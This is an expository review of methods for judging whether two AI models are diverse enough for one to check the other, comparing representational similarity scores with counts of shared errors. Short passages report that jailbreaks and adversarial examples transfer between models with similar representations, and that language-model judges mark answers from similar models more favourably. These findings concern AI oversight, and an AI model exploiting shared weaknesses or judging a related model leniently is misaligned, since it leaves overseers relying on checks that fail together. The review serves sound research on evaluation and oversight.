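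The overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences, but *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) retests the trend with calibrated scores.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different models may come to have similar representations. First, each additional task a model must do well rules out some representations. Second, if some representation is the best one for a training objective, large models are more likely to be able to express it, while two small models may end up with different approximations. A very large model could still reach the right answers in its own needlessly complicated way. Third, they suggest that deep networks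 tend towards simple solutions, and more strongly as they grow, which would make such complicated solutions less likely.

They also show mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of events, each of which corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. Under mild conditions, the ideal representation for this task satisfies

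dot product of a and b = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant.

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. If two observations would occur together 0.02% of the time by chance but actually do so 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.6. Because each image corresponds to exactly one sentence, these values are the same for images and for sentences. An image model and a language model that both reached the ideal would therefore have the same table of dot products, apart from a constant. Centring removes the constant, so their linear CKA would be 1.

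Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models cannot converge fully if their data hold different information. Captions leave out much of what an image shows, for example, and some sentences describe things no image can show. In their preliminary test, language models agreed more with vision models when the captions were more detailed. Huh and colleagues also limit the hypothesis to models that perform well on many tasks. A system built only to predict protein structures may have little in common with one built only to keep a car in its lane. If the hypothesis is right, pairing a general-purpose model with a specialised one is more likely to provide diversity than pairing two general-purpose models, as long as the specialised one can do the job.

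The hypothesis does not itself predict more joint failures. Huh and colleagues expect models that converge on reality to make fewer false statements as they grow. Suppose two models each improve from a 5% error rate to 1%, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Their joint failure rate falls from about 1.7% to 0.8%. But the second model is now wrong on 80% of the inputs that the first gets wrong, up from about a third, so it is much less useful as a check on the first.

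What the models converge on also matters. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the statistics in Huh and colleagues' proof are not a representation, so representations could not converge on them. The argument for joint failure doesn't depend on the Platonic explanation, because models that converge on the statistics of shared training data may also converge on its mistakes. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately.

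### Varying the overlap in data and tasks

The 78 vision models differed in many ways at once, so comparing them could not establish why the stronger ones were alike. Li and colleagues trained their own models so they could vary the overlap directly. In their experiments on data, they trained two networks of the same design on equally sized datasets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. The networks included image classifiers, small language models, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. For each training dataset, they trained ten pairs of image models or six pairs of language models and compared their representations with CKA.

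CKA rose steadily with the share of training examples the two models had in common, both on test data like the training data and on unfamiliar data, such as images of digits for classifiers trained to recognise objects. A few exceptions occurred among the autoencoders, which Li and colleagues attributed to the networks' small size. Even when the two training sets shared no examples, they came from the same source and covered the same categories. Two developers who scrape different pages of the same websites may therefore end up with similar models.

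Task overlap is harder to vary on its own. When Li and colleagues changed how many categories two image classifiers shared, or how many collections of text two language models shared, they also changed how many training examples the models shared. Similarity again generally rose with overlap, but classifiers trained on two of the image collections, CIFAR-100 and TinyImagenet, became less similar on familiar images. Li and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread of the representations at high overlap. That explanation is incomplete, because uniform scaling doesn't change CKA, so a wider spread alone cannot lower it.

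They therefore made a new dataset of images that combine coloured shapes and digits, and changed the labels while keeping the images the same for both models throughout. At the lowest overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each model learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest, both learned shape, digit and colour. CKA rose with the overlap. But the labels also became more detailed, from 8 and 10 categories at the lowest level to 800 for both models at the highest, so some of the increase in CKA may have come from learning finer distinctions rather than from learning the same ones.

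To compare the factors, Li and colleagues computed the mutual information between overlap and CKA, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

| What varied between the two models | Mutual information with CKA |
|---|---|
| Shared examples only | 0.360 |
| Shared tasks only, with identical images | 0.566 |
| Shared tasks and shared examples together | 0.747 |

The figures come from different datasets, so they do not establish that tasks matter more than data. They also measure how closely similarity follows overlap, not how much similarity rises with it. Li and colleagues used only small models and compared only networks of the same design. They note that there is no agreed CKA score above which two models count as strongly aligned.

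The later version of the paper, retitled *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, also covers diffusion models (a type of image generator) and large language models. It is more cautious than the first version, which concluded that overlap drives similarity, and describes the two as associated in many of the settings tested. The evidence is clear for models that classify images or text and weaker for models that generate text. This matters for cross-checking at work, where people mostly use models that generate text.

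### From similar representations to similar mistakes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. One made to fool a particular model often fools others too, which researchers call transfer. *Causes and Consequences* also reports that adversarial examples transfer more easily between vision models with more similar representations.

This evidence is relevant to the argument because ordinary test sets don't contain adversarial examples. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* also reports that language models with similar representations of harmless prompts tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

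In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose that adversarial attacks exploit interference between a network's features. A network often represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition, so the features have to share units and can interfere with one another. An attacker can change an input so that it activates one feature and disturbs another. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, the same features interfere in both, so an attack on one should work on the other. If this explanation is right, the geometry of a network's representations would indicate which inputs cause errors before anyone tries them.

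But networks can also share failures without having similar representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks that alter a model's input from attacks that alter its internal representation. It describes a simple mathematical setting in which two networks compute exactly the same function but represent inputs differently. Every input attack that succeeds on one network also succeeds on the other, while attacks on the representation are very unlikely to transfer. The researchers also created image jailbreaks that transferred between models that process both images and text, but only when the models' representations had similar geometry.

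Given these results, high similarity may be a reason to suspect shared weaknesses, but low similarity cannot rule them out, because two networks can compute the same function in different ways. This is a problem for claims of diversity, which would usually rest on low similarity. Also, adversarial examples are deliberately constructed, so two models that are vulnerable to the same attacks might not make the same mistakes on ordinary inputs.

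### Comparing decisions with decision variable correlation

The narrow version of the argument compares only what the models use to reach their answers, which avoids some of these problems. In the earlier example, models Y and Z had a CKA of 0.99 because their first units matched, even when both models based their answers only on their second units, which were uncorrelated.

In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones, Springer and colleagues developed a way to compare networks by only the features they use. They found that networks of different designs are much less similar than the usual metrics suggest, because correlations between features within an image inflate those metrics.

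Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, start from signal detection theory, a standard account of perceptual decisions. In this theory, an observer who has to choose between two options forms an internal quantity, the decision variable, and picks an option according to whether the quantity is above or below a threshold. Two observers with the same accuracy may find the same images difficult or quite different ones. Decision variable correlation (DVC) measures which is the case, using their internal representations:

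1. Choose two categories, such as boats and planes, and collect both networks' representations of the same images.
2. Reduce each representation to the same number of directions. Qian and colleagues keep the 25 with the most variance.
3. In each representation, find the axis that best separates the two categories. An image's position along the axis is its decision variable, and a position near the middle means that the image is hard to classify.
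4. Take the images of one category and correlate their positions in one network with their positions in the other.
5. Repeat this for the other category and for every other pair of categories, and average the results.

The method reduces a layer to 25 directions because the layer may have many thousands of units. With so many units and few images, many different axes separate the categories about equally well, so two identical networks might appear to differ only because the method produced different axes. The correlation has to be calculated within a single category because any two accurate networks put boats on one side and planes on the other. Pooling the categories would give a high correlation even if different boats were difficult for each network.

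Noise in the decision variables also lowers the correlation. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split each network's units (or each animal's recorded brain cells) into two halves and compute a decision variable from each half. The corrected score is

DVC = (average correlation between the two networks' halves) / (average correlation between halves of the same network),

where both averages are geometric means. If halves of different networks correlate at 0.4 and halves of the same network at 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.5.

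DVC can be related to joint failure more directly than CKA can. Suppose two networks each misclassify 5% of the images in a category, and their decision variables follow a joint normal distribution. With a DVC of 0.5, both networks are wrong on about 1.2% of the images, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.2, because most of the agreement in their decision variables concerns images that both classify correctly.

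Qian and colleagues used 3,200 images in eight categories and recordings of 100 brain cells from each of two macaque monkeys. The DVC between the two monkeys was about 0.57, but it averaged only 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 image classifiers, all trained on the same version of ImageNet. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower DVCs with the monkeys. This conflicts with the idea that better models and brains converge on the same representation, at least for the parts of the representation that separate these categories.

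Networks from the same design family had considerably higher DVCs with each other than with networks from other families. Overall, the networks resembled each other about as much as the monkeys resembled each other. Qian and colleagues conclude that the networks had not converged on a single solution, even though they had learned from the same images. Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, had found networks' errors more consistent than people's. Qian and colleagues argue that error consistency depends too much on the observers' accuracies and on how the answers are read out.

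DVC is limited because it uses a separating axis that the researchers compute instead of the network's own readout. It therefore describes the classifications a network could make from its representation, not the ones it does make. It also requires labelled images, which removes one advantage of examining internal representations. Keeping only the 25 strongest directions may leave out weak features that cause rare errors, although Qian and colleagues report that their results still held when they checked this choice.

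### Stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher joins the first few layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver, through a small connector, and trains only the connector. If the combined network is accurate, the sender's representation must contain the information the receiver's layers need, in a form that the connector can translate.

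Huh and colleagues cite several stitching results as evidence of convergence. Lenc and Vedaldi, who introduced the technique in 2015, connected a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places and found that the combination still worked well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained without labels were closely compatible with networks trained with them. Moschella and colleagues combined the first part of an English-language model with the last part of a French one without training a connector, by describing each input through its similarities to other inputs.

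Stitching has an advantage over CKA because it uses the receiver's own later layers. The combined network's accuracy can depend heavily on a weak pattern that those layers need, and is not improved by strong patterns they ignore. But a powerful enough connector can solve the task itself, which makes two unrelated networks appear compatible.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained sixteen small image classifiers of slightly different designs and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of layers in the sender to every block in the receiver. To check whether the connectors alone could make a stitched network accurate, they also stitched pairs in which one network was untrained. These combinations were usually inaccurate, except at the very beginning and end of the networks, where the untrained part is small enough for a connector to make up for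 it.

In the trained networks, a sender's layer was compatible with every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier. Even a late layer could feed an early one with little loss of accuracy. Hernandez and colleagues had expected each layer to be compatible only with its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours.

One possible reason is that these networks retain most of an image's details through all their layers. Hernandez and colleagues also suggest a "hacking hypothesis", in which the connector produces a representation that is unlike the receiver's usual ones but still leads to the right answer. For example, if a late layer in the sender has already identified a cat, the connector might only need to give the receiver a generic cat pattern. The receiver would then answer "cat" without contributing anything, and the combined network would repeat the sender's mistakes. In that case,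 high accuracy would not show that the two networks normally reach their answers in the same way.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained a second set of connectors to reproduce the receiver's usual representation as closely as possible. If the ordinary connectors were hacking the receiver, their output should have been much further from that representation than the second set's output. It was usually further, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than predicted, so the researchers could not draw a firm conclusion. A theorem about stitching and information is also relevant to this question.

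Stitching also does not show which inputs the two networks get wrong. If both networks are 95% accurate and the stitched network is 94% accurate, their errors may coincide almost completely or hardly at all. Checking would require labelled inputs, which the assessor could use to count joint failures directly.

### Shared invariances

A network is invariant to a change in its input if the change doesn't affect its representation, whereas a metric's invariances concern changes to the representation itself. Some of a network's invariances are useful, such as invariance to a slight change in lighting, but others cause mistakes. Suppose a model that reads invoices produces the same representation for "480" and "48.0". Whatever its readout, it must give the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong. A second model with the same invariance also gets at least one wrong, and if the two models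 give the same answer, they fail on the same invoice.

This reasoning links internal structure to errors without anyone having to find the troublesome invoice first. But it depends on knowing which changes a model is invariant to. Nanda and colleagues argue that ordinary metrics cannot measure this, because they compare two networks' representations of a fixed set of inputs and don't capture what happens when an input changes. Ordinary metrics are also symmetric, which makes them unsuitable for measuring shared invariance. A network that gives the same output for everything has all the invariances of any other network, but the other network need not have all of its invariances.

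Their alternative is called STIR (similarity through inverted representations). It takes one network as the reference and starts from a set of ordinary images. For each one, it generates a new image, beginning with random pixels and adjusting them until the reference network's representation is almost the same as for the original. The other network then processes both the original images and the generated ones:

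STIR = CKA(second network's representations of the originals, its representations of the generated images).

A score near 1 means the second network also treats the originals and the generated images alike. Nanda and colleagues repeat the procedure with different samples and average the scores.

They applied STIR to pairs of networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Some networks were trained normally, and others underwent adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples to teach a network so that small changes to its input no longer cause errors. The table gives two values where the result depends on which network was the reference. In the last row, the first value uses the normally trained network as the reference.

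| Pair of networks | CKA on ordinary images | STIR | Same answer on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with ordinary training | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 | 52% and 35% |
| Both with adversarial training | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 | 89% and 90% |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.41 and 0.51 | 14% and 56% |

The two networks with ordinary training are the most similar pair by CKA. But when Nanda and colleagues generated images that one of these networks represents like the originals, the other often gave a different answer. An assessor who relied on CKA would have concluded that the two networks were nearly interchangeable. The adversarially trained pair is the most similar by STIR, which matches how often the networks gave the same answers.

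Nanda and colleagues also tested the worst case by generating images that the reference network represents like the originals but the second network represents as differently as possible. STIR fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 for every pair, including the adversarially trained one, so even very similar networks respond differently to some inputs. But the generated images start as random pixels and may look nothing like the inputs users supply, so neither version of the test measures how often networks fail together in practice.

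Adversarial training made networks more alike in the DVC comparisons too. Qian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks correlated highly with one another but not with the monkeys. Jones and colleagues found that networks of different designs become more similar as they become more robust. Making each model more robust may therefore reduce the diversity of the set, though it may still be worthwhile if the models make fewer mistakes overall.

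### The disputed premises

People who would judge diversity from outputs alone can accept that overlapping data and tasks lead to shared mistakes, but they question whether similarity scores are good evidence of this. One dispute is whether high scores reflect convergence at all. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the reported alignment may come from chance correlations, which become easier to find as the number of possible correlations grows.

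They also deny that similar representations imply similar mistakes, because a model's answers depend on its readout as well. The narrow methods reduce this problem by focusing on what affects decisions, but DVC replaces the network's own readout, and a stitching connector can hide differences between two networks.

The remaining dispute is about untested inputs, which were the reason for looking inside the models. A similarity score is also measured on a particular set of inputs and may not hold for others. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared vision models on many image datasets and found that similarities between models on one dataset predicted their similarities on another better when the models had learned without labels than when they had learned to classify images or match them with text. The relationship between similarity and task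 performance also varied across datasets, and was strongest on those that covered a single domain.

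## The case for judging diversity from outputs alone

The argument for judging diversity from outputs alone is that joint failures occur in models' outputs, so an assessor should count them there instead of inferring them. On this view, internal similarity could matter only as a predictor of joint failures, and researchers can find out how well it predicts them only by counting them. If a similarity score and a count led to different conclusions about the same inputs, the assessor should rely on the count.

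Counts of joint failures are also easy to interpret. If two models both fail on 1.7% of test questions, someone who uses both can expect neither to be right on about 17 of every thousand queries, as long as the queries resemble the test. A representational similarity score, such as a CKA of 0.78, doesn't translate into an expected number of failures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, prefer output measures for practical reasons. Such measures work across model families and designs, and on models available only as an online service. Goel and colleagues also find outputs easier to interpret than internal representations, which they describe as noisy and complex. They cite an argument by Geirhos and colleagues that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. If so, shared mistakes, which an assessor can observe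 from outputs alone, are evidence of shared mechanisms. That inference is uncertain, but an assessor doesn't need it to measure how often two models fail together.

### CAPA

Goel and colleagues find two faults in error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident each model was. Their alternative for multiple-choice questions is chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It starts from the probability that each model gives to each option:

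observed agreement = average over questions of [p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + …],

where p₁(A) is the first model's probability for option A. This is how often the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The agreement expected from independent models is

expected agreement = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) × average of 1/(k − 1),

where c₁ and c₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The last factor assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. The final step is the same as for error consistency:

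CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a positive score means they agree more often. If the probabilities are unavailable, the user can assign a probability of 1 to each model's chosen answer. On questions with only two options, this version is identical to error consistency.

With more options, the two scores differ. Suppose the earlier pair of models, which each fail on 5% of inputs and fail together on about 1.7%, answer questions that all have four options, and each model gives only its chosen answer.

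| When both models fail, they give the same wrong answer | Joint failure rate | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.7% | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| One time in three, as by chance | 1.7% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Always | 1.7% | 0.30 | 0.31 |

CAPA is higher when the models give the same wrong answers, in which case comparing their answers gives no warning of the error. But CAPA stays above zero even if their wrong answers never match, because the models are still right together more often than independent models would be. An assessor who needs a fallback should look at the joint failure rate, which is the same in all three rows.

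Using probabilities can change the score much more. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two questions with two options each. The first model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to its top options, and the second assigns 0.7 and 0.6 to the same options. Both models therefore get the same question right and the same question wrong, so error consistency is 1. CAPA is only 0.21, because the models would often differ if they sampled answers from these probabilities.

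This makes CAPA depend on confidence as well as on similarity. Suppose two copies of one model answer questions with two options. They always give one option a probability of 0.6, and that option is right half the time. Observed agreement is 0.52, expected agreement is 0.5, and CAPA is 0.04. That score is fair if each copy samples its answers from these probabilities, because the copies then fail almost independently. If both always give the more probable option, they fail on exactly the same questions, and the score is badly misleading. An assessor should therefore calculate CAPA in a way that matches how the models will be used.

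CAPA uses labels only to compute the two averages c₁ and c₂. Someone could estimate these on a labelled sample and then measure observed agreement on a much larger unlabelled one, if the models are about as accurate on both. CAPA can therefore make use of unlabelled inputs, as internal metrics can.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether CAPA predicts how well one model checks another. Nine models judged whether 39 models' free-text answers were correct, without seeing an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and CAPA. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher marks and are also more similar to capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers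 from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on the multiple-choice version (41% compared with 51%).

### Accuracy and shared mistakes

Huh and colleagues argued that representations converge as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues asked whether mistakes do too. They took 130 language models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and compared their answers on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. Excluding models from the same developer made it less likely that one model was a modified version of another.

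Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both collections, including in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and most of the Big-Bench Hard tasks. Goel and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. Error consistency also rose with accuracy, but a measure that compares the models' probabilities without correcting for accuracy showed no clear trend.

The reported CAPA scores for individual pairs of models are low. Between models from different developers with similar accuracy and 7 or 8 billion parameters, CAPA was 0.01 to 0.04 for base models and 0.06 to 0.17 for versions trained further to follow instructions. These scores don't mean that the models' final answers rarely match, because CAPA is lower when models are uncertain, even if the models are identical.

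Similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among the instruction-trained models, perhaps because developers use similar data for that training. Goel and colleagues suspect that architecture matters less than training data. But in their comparison, a Falcon model built on the unusual Mamba architecture had less than half the similarity score with Llama and Mistral models that Falcon's ordinary Transformer had, both before and after instruction training. A different architecture may therefore provide some diversity, although the comparison covers only one Mamba model.

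*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models gave the same wrong answer to the questions they both got wrong. The paper covers more than 350 models, mostly using existing data from two leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
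| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random among wrong options | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 42.3% | 60% |
| Increase if the models have the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if they have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The increases come from regressions that estimate each factor's effect while holding the others constant. On HELM, which includes many commercial models, accuracy mattered far more than having the same developer. We would therefore expect two accurate models from different companies to share more wrong answers than two mediocre models from the same company. The factors explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, and the rest has other causes.

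Answers to ordinary test questions can reveal that two models fail together, without access to either model's internals. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A buyer who chose both because they had different makers would have gained almost no diversity.

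A weakness of the measure is that it doesn't count how often both models are wrong. Two very accurate models may fail together on only a few questions and still give the same wrong answer on most of those. Those few questions may also be unusual. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, and accurate models may choose them more often. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, since two models that gave the correct answer would appear to share an error.

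In another experiment, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The models' departures from human ratings were again correlated, more strongly among accurate models. Having the same developer had no clear effect. They then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked its interviewees independently at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable for the job, so some of the shared rejections were correct.

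### Errors across different developers

Studies from 2026 suggest that coming from different developers is weak evidence that two models will make different errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation.

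If k forecasters have equally variable errors with a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent forecasters would. For three models and r = 0.77, this is about 1.2, close to the figure of 1.3 that Spiro gives. Asking all three is therefore little better than asking one.

However, these correlations overstate how much the models have in common, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. If one forecaster always answered 30% and another always answered 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated. Some of the correlation therefore reflects events that nobody could foresee. Two other results do suggest that the models share faults. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The site's human forecasters also did much better,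 with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model, so some of the events were foreseeable.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the shared outcome by using error consistency. They gave several models from the Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families the same 300 claims and evidence, and asked for one of four verdicts on each claim: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information.

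| Pair of models | Error consistency | Same wrong verdict when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B | 0.78 | 115 of 124 claims |
| Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B | 0.52 | 65 of 88 claims |
| Qwen 9B and Gemma 31B | 0.51 | 62 of 88 claims |

Of all pairs of different models, Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B made the most similar errors, even though they come from different families. Both were wrong on 124 claims, when about 66 would be expected if they had failed independently. One reason is that both often answered "not enough information" where the professional fact-checkers had reached a verdict. For example, one claim named two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the evidence did not name them. The two larger models therefore declined to decide, while Qwen 9B accepted the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that the larger models may have followed their instructions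 more strictly than the fact-checkers followed theirs. The models may therefore share a standard of proof more than a weakness in reading, but the effect is the same for someone who needs a verdict.

They also tested a procedure in which some models supplied quotations as evidence and another model, the auditor, decided what each quotation proved. When Qwen 27B supplied the quotations, the procedure's errors became more independent of Qwen 27B's own verdicts if the auditor was the less cautious Qwen 9B, but not if it was Gemma. The combination with Qwen 9B had an error consistency of only 0.34 with Qwen 27B, and letting it overrule Qwen 27B raised correct verdicts from 156 to 186. But Qwen 9B also got 186 right on its own, so the more diverse combination was no better than choosing the best single model.

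Results on other tasks are mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. Different models' errors correlated at 0.59, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. At that correlation, 30 estimates from different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), two newer models from different developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, estimated how strongly various factors affect an outcome. Their errors correlated at 0.96, although on some datasets the correlation fell once the analysis removed one shared source of error.

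The results for translation are quite different. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) assesses four models' English translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language. Of the 150 passages with a major error in at least one translation, 132 had such an error in only one model's translation. This probably understates the overlap, because the assessment covered only translations that differed unusually from existing ones, and 322 of the 600 translations of these passages went unjudged. Still, it is a reason to measure shared errors on the task in question instead of assuming that a figure from multiple-choice tests applies to every task.

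### What counts as independent

Critics can accept these counts and still dispute their interpretation. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the analyst would expect from independent models. Goel and colleagues based their expectation on accuracy, and Kim and colleagues assumed that each wrong option was equally likely. Neither baseline accounts for some questions being harder than others.

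Jo and colleagues added difficulty with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to analyse exams. In its simplest form,

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. They estimated these values from the answers of 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. They then subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result and measured whether the remainders were still correlated between models.

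Most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared. On HELM, some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so a failure to find excess agreement may only mean that the baseline was too flexible.

The choice of models also affects the result, because models that all have the same weaknesses can look diverse when they are analysed on their own. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost uncorrelated, although they probably share designs and training data. The method had treated their shared mistakes as evidence that those questions were hard. The correlation between OpenAI's models became visible once the analysis included other companies' models, which got some of those questions right.

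For this reason, Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the models on HELM are independent. They may all be too similar for the method to detect what they share. The evidence for shared structure is better on Hugging Face, where the models formed two clusters when the researchers allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one. These clusters matched the models' developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects.

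A supporter of output tests can reply that the choice of baseline changes how joint failures are explained, not how many occur. In the earlier example, where errors coincide only because some inputs are harder than others, most of the 1.7% joint failure rate is excess over a baseline that uses accuracy alone, but none of it is excess over a baseline that accounts for difficulty. Someone who relies on the second model as a check gets the same number of undetected failures either way.

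Jo and colleagues' analysis also treats each answer option as a separate item, so if nearly every model picks the same wrong option, the analysis counts that option as difficult to reject. But a second model is least likely to catch a mistake that nearly every model makes. A baseline that removes such mistakes is useful for finding out whether two models have a special connection, but unsuitable for deciding whether one can safely check the other.

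The explanation matters more when someone wants to reduce joint failures. If the same inputs are hard for all available models, replacing the second model will not help, and the user may need a human reviewer or another kind of check. If the failures come from training data that only some models share, a different model may do better. One way to compare candidates is to use the other models as a baseline. For each pair of models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which proposes predicting joint failure by compressing models' answers, estimates how often the other models' wrong answers to each question match. A pair whose wrong answers match little more often than this baseline is diverse only relative to those models.

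Jo and colleagues recommend that analysts justify their choice of models, questions and baselines, repeat the analysis with several reasonable baselines, and investigate any differences in the results. Analysts making a claim about diversity should also report the raw joint failure rate because, unlike the other figures, it does not depend on a baseline.

### Free-text answers and untested inputs

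Output measures are easiest to apply to multiple-choice questions. Free text is harder to compare because two answers can be worded differently but contain the same mistake, or look alike but differ in one crucial number. For short answers that must match a reference exactly, Goel and colleagues suggest a version of CAPA that assumes independent models would never give the same wrong answer by chance. They leave longer answers to future research, and Jo and colleagues say it is unclear what baseline would suit free text. An assessor can still have people mark each answer as right or wrong and then count joint failures, though this takes much more work.

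The more serious objection concerns untested inputs. More questions help reveal joint failures that are fairly common. With 12,000 questions, two models that are each wrong 5% of the time would fail together on about 30 if their errors were independent and about 200 if their errors correlated at 0.3. That difference is easy to detect, but even a test of that size cannot rule out joint failures that are very rare or that occur on kinds of input it left out.

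Users can continue the test after they start using the models. If a question has a single right answer and the two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so a person can review those cases. Reviewing only disagreements would miss every case where both models gave the same wrong answer, so someone also has to check a random sample of the cases where the models agreed. These checks find new kinds of joint failure only after they have begun, which may be too late if a single failure does great harm.

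Similarity scores also depend on the inputs used to compare the models, so looking inside the models does not automatically solve the problem of untested inputs. A score would help with those only if similarity on one set of inputs predicted joint failures on a different set better than joint failures on the first set did. To show this, supporters of the score would need to count joint failures on both sets.

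## Whether a high score reflects anything the models have learned

A similarity score can help to predict joint failure only if it depends on what the two models have learned. But scores also depend on layer width, the number of layers the assessor searches, the choice of inputs, and sometimes a single unusual input. Some of these influences can make unrelated models look alike, so an assessor might reject a useful backup. Others can make models that behave identically look different, which is the more dangerous error when the score is used to claim that models are diverse.

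### Wide layers and few inputs

Even if two networks have nothing in common, their units will correlate slightly by chance in any finite sample, and a comparison of wide layers adds up a huge number of these small correlations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić calculate the total in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They consider two unrelated layers with d_x and d_y units, in which every unit has a variance of 1 and varies independently of the others. The cross-covariance matrix has one entry for each pair of units, and with n inputs the square of each entry averages 1/(n − 1). The expected sum of the squared entries, or cross-covariance energy, is therefore

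d_x·d_y / (n − 1).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the numerator of linear CKA. The denominator comes from each layer's covariance with itself. If both layers have d units, each of these matrices has d diagonal entries close to 1 and about d² other entries, whose squares again average about 1/n. The squares add up to about d + d²/n, so for two unrelated layers

linear CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d).

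For layers with 4,096 units, this is 0.95 with 200 inputs and still 0.29 with 10,000. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) quote an approximation from earlier statistical work, d/(n + d + 1), that gives almost the same result.

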